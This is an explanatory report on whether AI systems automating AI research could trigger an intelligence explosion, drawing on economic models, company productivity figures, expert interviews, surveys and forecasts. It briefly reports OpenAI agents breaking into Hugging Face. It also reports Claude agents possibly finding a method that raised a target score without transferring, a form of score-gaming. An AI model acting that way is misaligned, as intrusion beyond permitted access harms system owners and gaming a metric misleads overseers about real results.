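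The replies from Whitfill and Wu weaken two of these points. If companies use better algorithms to improve their largest models, experiments at the frontier remain as demanding as before. The ability to learn from small runs also helps only once. If a company can learn as much from one small run as from a run a thousand times larger, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number doesn't keep growing. To escape the bottleneck permanently, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. This is conceivable, but nobody has shown that AI can do it.

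A direct experiment would tell us more than another analysis of old data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to cut the cost. Companies could also take the cheaper step of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

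### Whether better algorithms need larger models

Past gains in efficiency may have depended on growing computing power as well as new ideas. In a 2025 paper, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pretraining (the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict text) improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the best algorithms help mainly at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, developers might run out of improvements that work at the scale they had already reached.

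Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose an AI model's capability equals its training computing power multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, that same computing power and the quality of its algorithms. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling only the quality of the algorithms adds nothing, because the computing power is now the smaller number. Doubling both raises capability to 40,000. Someone who watched both grow together could easily credit the algorithms with gains they could not have produced alone.

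The best reply is that developers found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of computing power, but AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would look for them. University researchers, who can't afford large training runs, already do so to some extent. This means that Gundlach's finding needn't stop an explosion, and also that past rates of progress are a poor guide to how fast one would go.

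Training time could also slow the process, even with good algorithms. A company can use a more efficient algorithm to train a better model or to finish training sooner, but it can't put the whole gain toward both. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in efficiency, which could cut a two-month training run to about three weeks and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. If such gains continue, training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

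### The strength of the whole feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage by which the result changes when the cause changes by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

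They filled in two of the three from existing data:

1. For the return to research they used an r of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. For the effect of algorithms on capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of one point takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. For the effect of capability on research effort they had almost no evidence, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

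To gain a point, a company needs algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. With an r of 1, it needs about 15% more research effort to keep making such gains at the same pace. If a model that is one point better adds more than 15% to research effort, the next point takes less time than the last, and if it adds less, the next point takes longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this 15% threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

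They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, which is 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Output would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

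The 9% is probably too high for that period. It relies on staff's self-reports, and a gain in a person's output is larger than the gain in research effort, which also depends on computing power. The staff were also describing a different model, Mythos Preview. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest point may have contributed more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

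The threshold is even less certain than the estimate. It depends on r, and their value of 1 comes from the same shortcut that was wrong by a factor of three for Stockfish. They also list several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. If research effort triples each year, as they assume, these estimates imply very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
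|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All AI software | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All AI software | 2.1 | 7% |

A 9% gain per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration under the highest estimate, but AI isn't close under the lowest. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, since companies now use far more AI labour, which would lower r and raise the threshold. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. It is still the best available, mainly because it shows which numbers AI companies would have to publish to settle the question.

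AI can also speed up its own development through revenue loops, in which it earns money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three economists, which works out when several loops together produce an acceleration. In the simplest version, the loops' strengths add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loops added 0.5, the total would exceed 1 although neither part did alone. This makes some acceleration more likely than it would be with the software loop alone, but the revenue loops would act more slowly because building data centres takes time.

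An acceleration in AI research might also be narrow. AI progresses fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. AI systems could keep getting better at improving algorithms while learning little about running a business or planning a military campaign. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it could broaden, for instance if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

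### Amplification without a visible speed-up

If AI research did cross the threshold, nobody might notice at first. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, in which a disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. His "reproduction number" for AI research compares how much an improvement in AI helps further research with how much harder further research has become:

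reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / increase in difficulty

The share that survives allows for losses between a better model and its successor. AI-written code may wait for human review or fail a security check, and a good idea may wait for computing time. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, half of that gain gets through, and the next improvement is 4% harder to find. The number is then 5% divided by 4%, or 1.25, so each gain leads to a somewhat larger one in the next round.

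In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether it is self-amplifying. The time needed to develop each new AI model also limits how fast the amplification can go. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and six months between AI models, a small extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, however much research the company does. A company that had just crossed the threshold would therefore see almost nothing unusual on its charts. With a reproduction number of 2, the gain could double in as little as six months.

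Companies could also cross the threshold together. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gets a boost of 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared software and departing staff. The combined number is 1.1, so the two together amplify their improvements although neither does alone. An auditor who inspected each company separately would miss this effect.

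Burtsev's argument is mathematical, and he does not estimate the number's current value. The argument is also less frightening than it may sound, because amplification that nobody can detect is still slow, and it stops if research gets hard enough. In his model, a burst of self-improvement ends when researchers have used up most of what their current approach offers, unless somebody finds a new one. The argument implies that companies need to measure how much each new model helps to build the next, because they could act too late if they wait for a bend in the capability charts.

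### AI's contribution to research so far

The companies' own figures show AI doing a large and fast-growing share of the work, but none directly measures how much faster research has become.

| Measure | Date | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | April–June 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts lines of code, not their value |
| Own output, as estimated by Anthropic's research staff | March 2026 | About 4 times | People may misjudge their own output |
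| Own output, as estimated by technical workers in a METR survey | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | The same |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding | Six months to July 2026 | Grew 100-fold | Shows use, not results |

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. There is also good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own output. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, AI tools made experienced software developers slower. The tools have improved enormously since, so that result is weak evidence about 2026, but it shows why surveys are a poor substitute for experiments.

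Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, research goes only twice as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, because people still have to do the remaining 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a model in which better AI gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it covers only whether AI thought can replace human thought.

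Anthropic responds that most AI progress doesn't need rare insight. Big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI is already good at that. Mythos Preview made a small training program run 52 times as fast, while Claude Opus 4 achieved only about a threefold speed-up in May 2025. On the most open-ended coding tasks at the company, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic acknowledges that people may not be able to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, in which case human review would limit the pace of the work.

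The company's most impressive example is a research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained by a weak supervisor normally does worse than one trained on correct answers, and the project aimed to close that gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents were trying to raise a particular score, and they may have found a method that worked mainly for that score.

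METR found clearer signs of diminishing returns when it had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, had more success with the harder improvements. The cost curve for the agents came from a single run, and better models may find harder improvements.

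There is less evidence on whether AI can carry out whole research projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses both in taste, meaning judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but the weakness in taste fits the other evidence from practice, in which AI does best when people have already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success.

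## What AI experts expect

AI experts disagree on whether automated AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. Most researchers who discuss it expect AI to do more and more of this research, and few call self-improvement impossible. They differ on how much faster progress would get and whether today's methods can take AI that far.

AI experts often reach different conclusions from the same facts. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University policy centre, describes two reactions to researchers' growing use of AI tools. Some observers see the start of the feedback loop that I. J. Good described, while others see a change as mundane as the switch from machine code to modern programming languages. The experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but CSET concluded that the possibility was serious enough to prepare for.

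### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted interviews in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) agreed. Seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions, eight came from conference workshops on related topics, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Field and colleagues call them "leading researchers", though five of the nine academics were PhD students.

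Twenty of the 25 experts named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

In 16 of the interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 of the 20 researchers who feared automated research also had such doubts. Eighteen said that automation would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand, regulate or control it. Both could happen without explosive growth if progress became several times faster.

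The doubts were mostly about familiar limits. Eleven participants mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. But one professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough in self-improvement.

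These interviews can't show what share of AI researchers hold any of these views. Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject or thought hard about it, and the 157 who didn't take part may have found it less interesting or less worrying. A programme that trains people in AI safety research funded the study, and the interviewers found some participants through contacts they had made there. The study included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, so a few different volunteers could have changed the pattern. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants by how seriously they took the risk, and only one person worked out the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed.

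The definition they gave participants is also ambiguous. It describes AI systems that build successors "faster and better than the last time", resulting in "exponential growth". The first phrase suggests faster-than-exponential growth, so participants who accepted the definition might have had either kind in mind.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues. The group ran the survey in 2023, before AI agents wrote much of the code at AI companies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

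One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion. It said that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts reports how likely 299 respondents thought it was that this argument was broadly correct:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
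| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Only 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong, but this doesn't measure how many expected an intelligence explosion. The argument concerns all technology, so someone who expected AI software to improve rapidly while factories and drug trials slowed everything else should have answered "unlikely". The argument also covers only what would happen if AI did most research, so someone who thought it never would could still have answered "likely".

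Wording also greatly affected the answers about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. YouGov saw a similar effect when it asked the public about the end of the human race.

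Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The forecasts of when AI would overtake people depended even more on wording. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

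About 15% of the people invited took part. People who worry about AI may be more eager to answer such a survey, but so may enthusiasts, and the busiest people at AI companies may not have time. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, argues that critics underestimate how robust the surveys are. A low response rate does not prove that a survey is biased, but the people who didn't answer this one could hold quite different views, and the wording effects would remain even if everyone had replied.

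*Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), found that 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AI with general human abilities. This counts against the view that companies only need more chips. It is weaker evidence about the limits of self-improvement, because AI systems that do research might discover the missing approach themselves.

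### The September 2026 paper

The best-known recent case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously is a paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible.

Their mechanism is the familiar feedback loop between better AI and a larger AI research workforce. They estimate the possible size of that workforce as follows:

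1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.)
2. In tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives between 2 million and 200 million.

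This calculation assumes today's running costs and uses all of the company's capacity for running models, which would leave none for paying customers. With a tenth of that capacity, OpenAI would still have the equivalent of 2 million researchers on the central estimate.

To show why the extra researchers would matter, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that companies had only a tenth of their present staff. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This argument is weaker than it looks, because losing people can hurt much more than adding people helps. A restaurant with ten cooks would barely function if it lost nine, but adding ninety to the same kitchen would not let it serve ten times as many meals. The computing power available for experiments limits what extra AI researchers can achieve in the same way.

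The projection that a year's progress might take about five weeks comes from the simple model of research with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of estimates for three branches of AI research, and they give an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI starts doing all the research.

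The value of λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, is 1.4, which is hard to believe because λ can't exceed 1 in Jones's model. Halving both λ and β keeps r the same and gives a more plausible λ of 0.7. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17, which would still be very rapid but would give governments over a year longer to respond.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on each obstacle is incomplete:

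- On diminishing returns, the estimates favour an explosion but come from limited data and simplified models. In two of the three branches, the plausible range for r includes values below 1.
- On computing power, they call the evidence mixed and cite the limited data from Whitfill and Wu.
- On data, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can generate its own feedback in coding, but biology may need slow and expensive experiments.
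- On tasks that are hard to automate, they rely on a theoretical model and lack data on which tasks these will be.
- On slow steps such as training runs, they have no direct evidence.

They also warn that economists have tested models like theirs only where growth was a few percent a year. They argue only that an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for, so someone could accept everything in the paper and still think an explosion less likely than not.

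Their first priority is better information. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists estimate r. Without such a requirement, companies might reveal little. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research AI for internal or government use. Almost all interviewees favoured transparency, but they were split on fixed "red lines" that AI must not cross.

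Chan and colleagues also suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, developing ways to verify international agreements, and holding war games to rehearse for an intelligence explosion. They recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In his view, they do not understand the physical world, lack lasting memory and cannot really plan. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received as text. He expects human-level AI to come from systems that learn to predict how the world will change, and sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to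 dominate.

His objection is stronger against human-level AI in general than against automated AI research. An AI system can improve training code without knowing what happens to a glass when someone pushes the table. Planning and memory matter more for this work, since a research project can last for months. His point about dominance is reasonable, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm without any apparent wish to dominate.

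The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike those in their training. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he proposed combining them with systems that follow explicit rules. If he is right, AI might do routine research well but struggle with new ideas, which are by definition unlike the training data. Progress since 2022 makes the article's title hard to defend, but much of that progress came from letting AI run programs and learn from checkable answers, not simply from making models larger. Marcus could fairly count some of this as support for his view. Despite his doubts about AI's abilities, he urged the United States Senate in 2023 to regulate it.

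Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity changed the economy greatly, but this took decades because businesses had to reorganise before they could benefit. They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it, and recommend ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions.

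Slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow AI research, since a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once. But Chan and colleagues accept part of the argument about what would happen outside the company, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also cite work that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote on unreliable AI agents. The two groups differ more over whether people could keep control of very capable systems than over how quickly factories and hospitals would change.

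Being sceptical about fast progress therefore isn't the same as being relaxed about AI:

| Position | Held by | View of self-improvement | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion is plausible | Chan and colleagues | Could compress years of progress into months | Possibly extreme, so governments should prepare now |
| Change will be gradual | Some of the researchers in the interviews | Already helping, with no sudden start | Varies from person to person |
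| Language models are the wrong design | LeCun | Human-level AI needs a different approach | Designers can give AI safe goals |
| Neural networks are unreliable on their own | Marcus | Likely to struggle with new ideas | Serious enough for strong regulation |
| AI is a normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects will spread slowly | Manageable with safeguards |
| Superintelligence would be fatal | Yudkowsky and Soares | Fast or slow, it leads to disaster | Everyone dies if anyone builds it |

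### How jobs and selection affect expert views

People at AI companies may overestimate AI because they have a financial stake in it and because those who believe in the technology are more likely to apply for the jobs. Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, advises readers to take insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt". One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the companies need to raise enormous sums every year, so they have to manage investors' expectations.

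But company staff also see new systems first. A researcher who had left one of the companies told the interviewers that people inside them remembered earlier arguments about AI and had seen them fail. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the staff's confidence comes from better information and how much comes from being around people who share it.

Academics face pressure in the other direction. They described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said colleagues might treat someone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot". This culture protects against hype, but it can also keep people from examining an idea at all, and some of the academics had given little thought to an intelligence explosion. National culture may matter too. A professor from China reported that people there thought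 an explosion was impossible or years away, though one person's account is weak evidence about a whole country.

The sceptics also have a stake in the debate. LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops the kind of AI he recommends, and Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor have written books criticising exaggerated claims about AI. People who research AI safety mostly chose the field because they were already worried, and their funding depends partly on others sharing the worry.

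People who are skeptical about AI progress can still fear its results. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, participants from the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI often criticized claims that progress would be easy, but they gave an extremely bad outcome more than twice the probability that the most-cited AI authors did. Training in philosophy may make people more willing to take remote possibilities seriously, or it may leave them less aware of how engineers solve problems.

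The September 2026 paper combines several of these interests. According to Stan, the authors wrote in a personal capacity, and Dawn Song, listed in the paper under the University of California, Berkeley, is also a vice president at Meta. Two other authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, helped write the theoretical model the paper uses for hard-to-automate tasks. The 22 signatures therefore shouldn't count as 22 independent assessments, though these ties don't make the argument wrong.

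The same applies to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. They said that their employers were close to fully automating AI research and asked the American government to build the capacity to control its pace. The think tank IFP examined these claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but found that people understand much less about how much acceleration would follow and how dangerous it would be. Insiders know most about the progress towards automation, so their letter is better evidence on that than on the acceleration or the danger.

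Views deserve some extra weight when they go against a person's apparent interests, as did those of the company researcher who expected gradual change and the professor who saw no obstacle. But these two people may be unusual, and their forecasts could be wrong even if self-interest didn't influence them.

### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Experts have often underestimated how soon AI could do particular tasks. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but language models could do it by 2023. In a 2009 survey of 21 conference participants, which Müller and Bostrom describe, the median estimate for when AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds was 2030. By 2023, GPT-4 was passing exams for law graduates. In 2022 LeCun said that even a far more powerful text-trained model would never learn that an object on a table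 moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

One of the researchers interviewed in 2025 guessed that the length of tasks AI can manage would have to double five more times to reach 40 hours, at about four months per doubling. That would take until spring 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours by spring 2026, fewer than two doublings short of 40.

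Forecasts about whole jobs have more often overestimated the speed of progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists, about 18% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still working, and Hinton later said he had been thinking only about reading scans.

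A more recent forecast, about AI research itself, also missed. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code. Amodei was wrong about the date, but his forecast was more accurate than the view that it was absurd.

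These examples were chosen because their outcomes are clear, so they can't establish how often experts err in each direction. They do suggest caution about forecasts of automated AI research. This work consists largely of digital tasks with checkable results, but it is also a whole job that requires judgement, so forecasters could err in either direction.

Some current forecasts will soon be testable. Marcus has bet the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI won't be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. AI would be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to extrapolations that Chan and colleagues call tentative.

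## The public and experts on the same questions

Experts are far more positive about AI than the public is, and they expect it to improve faster. It is much less clear which group thinks a catastrophe is more likely. Few studies allow a fair comparison, because pollsters mostly ask the public how worried they are, while researchers mostly ask experts for dates and probabilities.

### Attitudes to AI

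The Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults, from 12 to 18 August 2024, and to 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, from 14 August to 31 October. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report these answers among others:

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
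| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 58% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
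| Very or extremely concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

Experts and the public disagree sharply about whether AI will do good, but hardly at all about oversight. More experts (61%) than members of the public (50%) expected AI to harm elections. Experts can evidently be enthusiastic about AI without having much trust in the companies that build it, though their trust varies by employer. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses.

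Pew found its experts by listing everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of these were research meetings, such as NeurIPS, and others were about business, government or ethics. The list came to 8,377 people, of whom 12% completed the survey. Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 21% at private businesses, and 40% were students. Using conference lists is a reasonable way to reach people who work on AI, but most of them probably don't study whether AI could improve itself. Pew also couldn't weight the answers to correct for who replied, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

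The experts differed from the public in sex and ethnicity, which may explain part of the gap. About three quarters of the experts were men and half were Asian. In the public sample, 22% of men and 12% of women were positive about AI's effect on the country, as were 31% of Asian adults. But among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women were positive, so experts were still about three times as likely to be positive as members of the public of the same sex.

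Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in what people stand to gain from AI. In both groups, 73% expected AI to reduce the number of cashier jobs. A cashier who expects this has less reason than an AI researcher to look forward to the next 20 years.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about AI's effect on the country over 20 years. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is 25 points higher.

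The institute's public respondents probably seem warmer toward AI because the institute drew most of them from people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. It weights their answers to match the population, but weighting can't easily remove an unusual interest in forecasting. Americans as a whole had probably not warmed to AI that much in the meantime, since only 18% in Annenberg's survey that summer expected it to have a positive impact on the country over ten years. The institute's figures therefore probably understate how much ordinary Americans' attitudes differ from those of experts.

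### Expected speed of progress

The institute's panel is still the best source on expected speed, because experts, superforecasters and the public all give their forecasts in the same form. It began in 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts were economists or worked on AI policy, so the panel is not mainly a survey of people who build AI. The superforecasters had earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

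Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. It also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
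| Year AI completes 8-hour tasks with 80% success (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Importance of AI by 2040 (mean) | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

The public expected the slowest progress and the smallest effect. Its forecast for the end of 2026 was close to the experts', and the groups diverged only over the longer run. The public's two answers about time horizons are hard to reconcile. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so a forecast of 3 hours by December implies one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings, yet the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was more than ten years later.

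The experts' answers have a milder form of the same problem. Their medians imply that the horizon would double about every seven months until the end of 2026, and then take nearly three years to double again. The medians come from separate questions, so it's possible that no single panelist held both views. Some may also have expected shortages of chips or power to slow progress. But many people, including experts, seem to have read a recent trend correctly and then chosen a distant date because the achievement sounded distant.

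On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the experts'. If the horizon kept doubling about every four months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2026. For it to reach eight hours in 2030, as the experts forecast, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years.

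The panel's experts had also appeared too cautious in an earlier round of questions about AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are tests with clear scores, and AI has improved fastest on such tests, so experts could underestimate progress on them and still be right about the wider economy.

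The panel's dates for general AI are much later. The institute set a demanding definition:

- A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job.
- It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

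The experts' forecast of general AI by 2050 is conditional. Half of 80% is 40%, so their figures imply roughly a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

All three groups moved towards expecting a larger effect from AI between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Among people surveyed both times, the mean forecast on the ten-point scale rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public, which had started with the lowest forecast.

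### The chance of catastrophe

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the best-known comparison of probabilities, a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median estimate was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, it was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

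The choice of experts may explain some of this gap. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with nine percent of the superforecasters. But there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill at short-term questions extends to events decades away or to technical subjects like AI.

The institute also surveyed the public. When it asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. The median fell to 1 in 15 million when the institute used a format that made very small chances easier to express.

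These two answers differ by a factor of about 750,000, so the 5% is weak evidence of what the public believed. Someone asked for a percentage will probably pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. A person who thinks extinction is nearly impossible might write 1% without meaning a one-in-a-hundred chance. The other format may have pushed answers too low by making people think of very rare events. One of the institute's employees later wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and that they had not thought much about this kind of framing when they designed the tournament.

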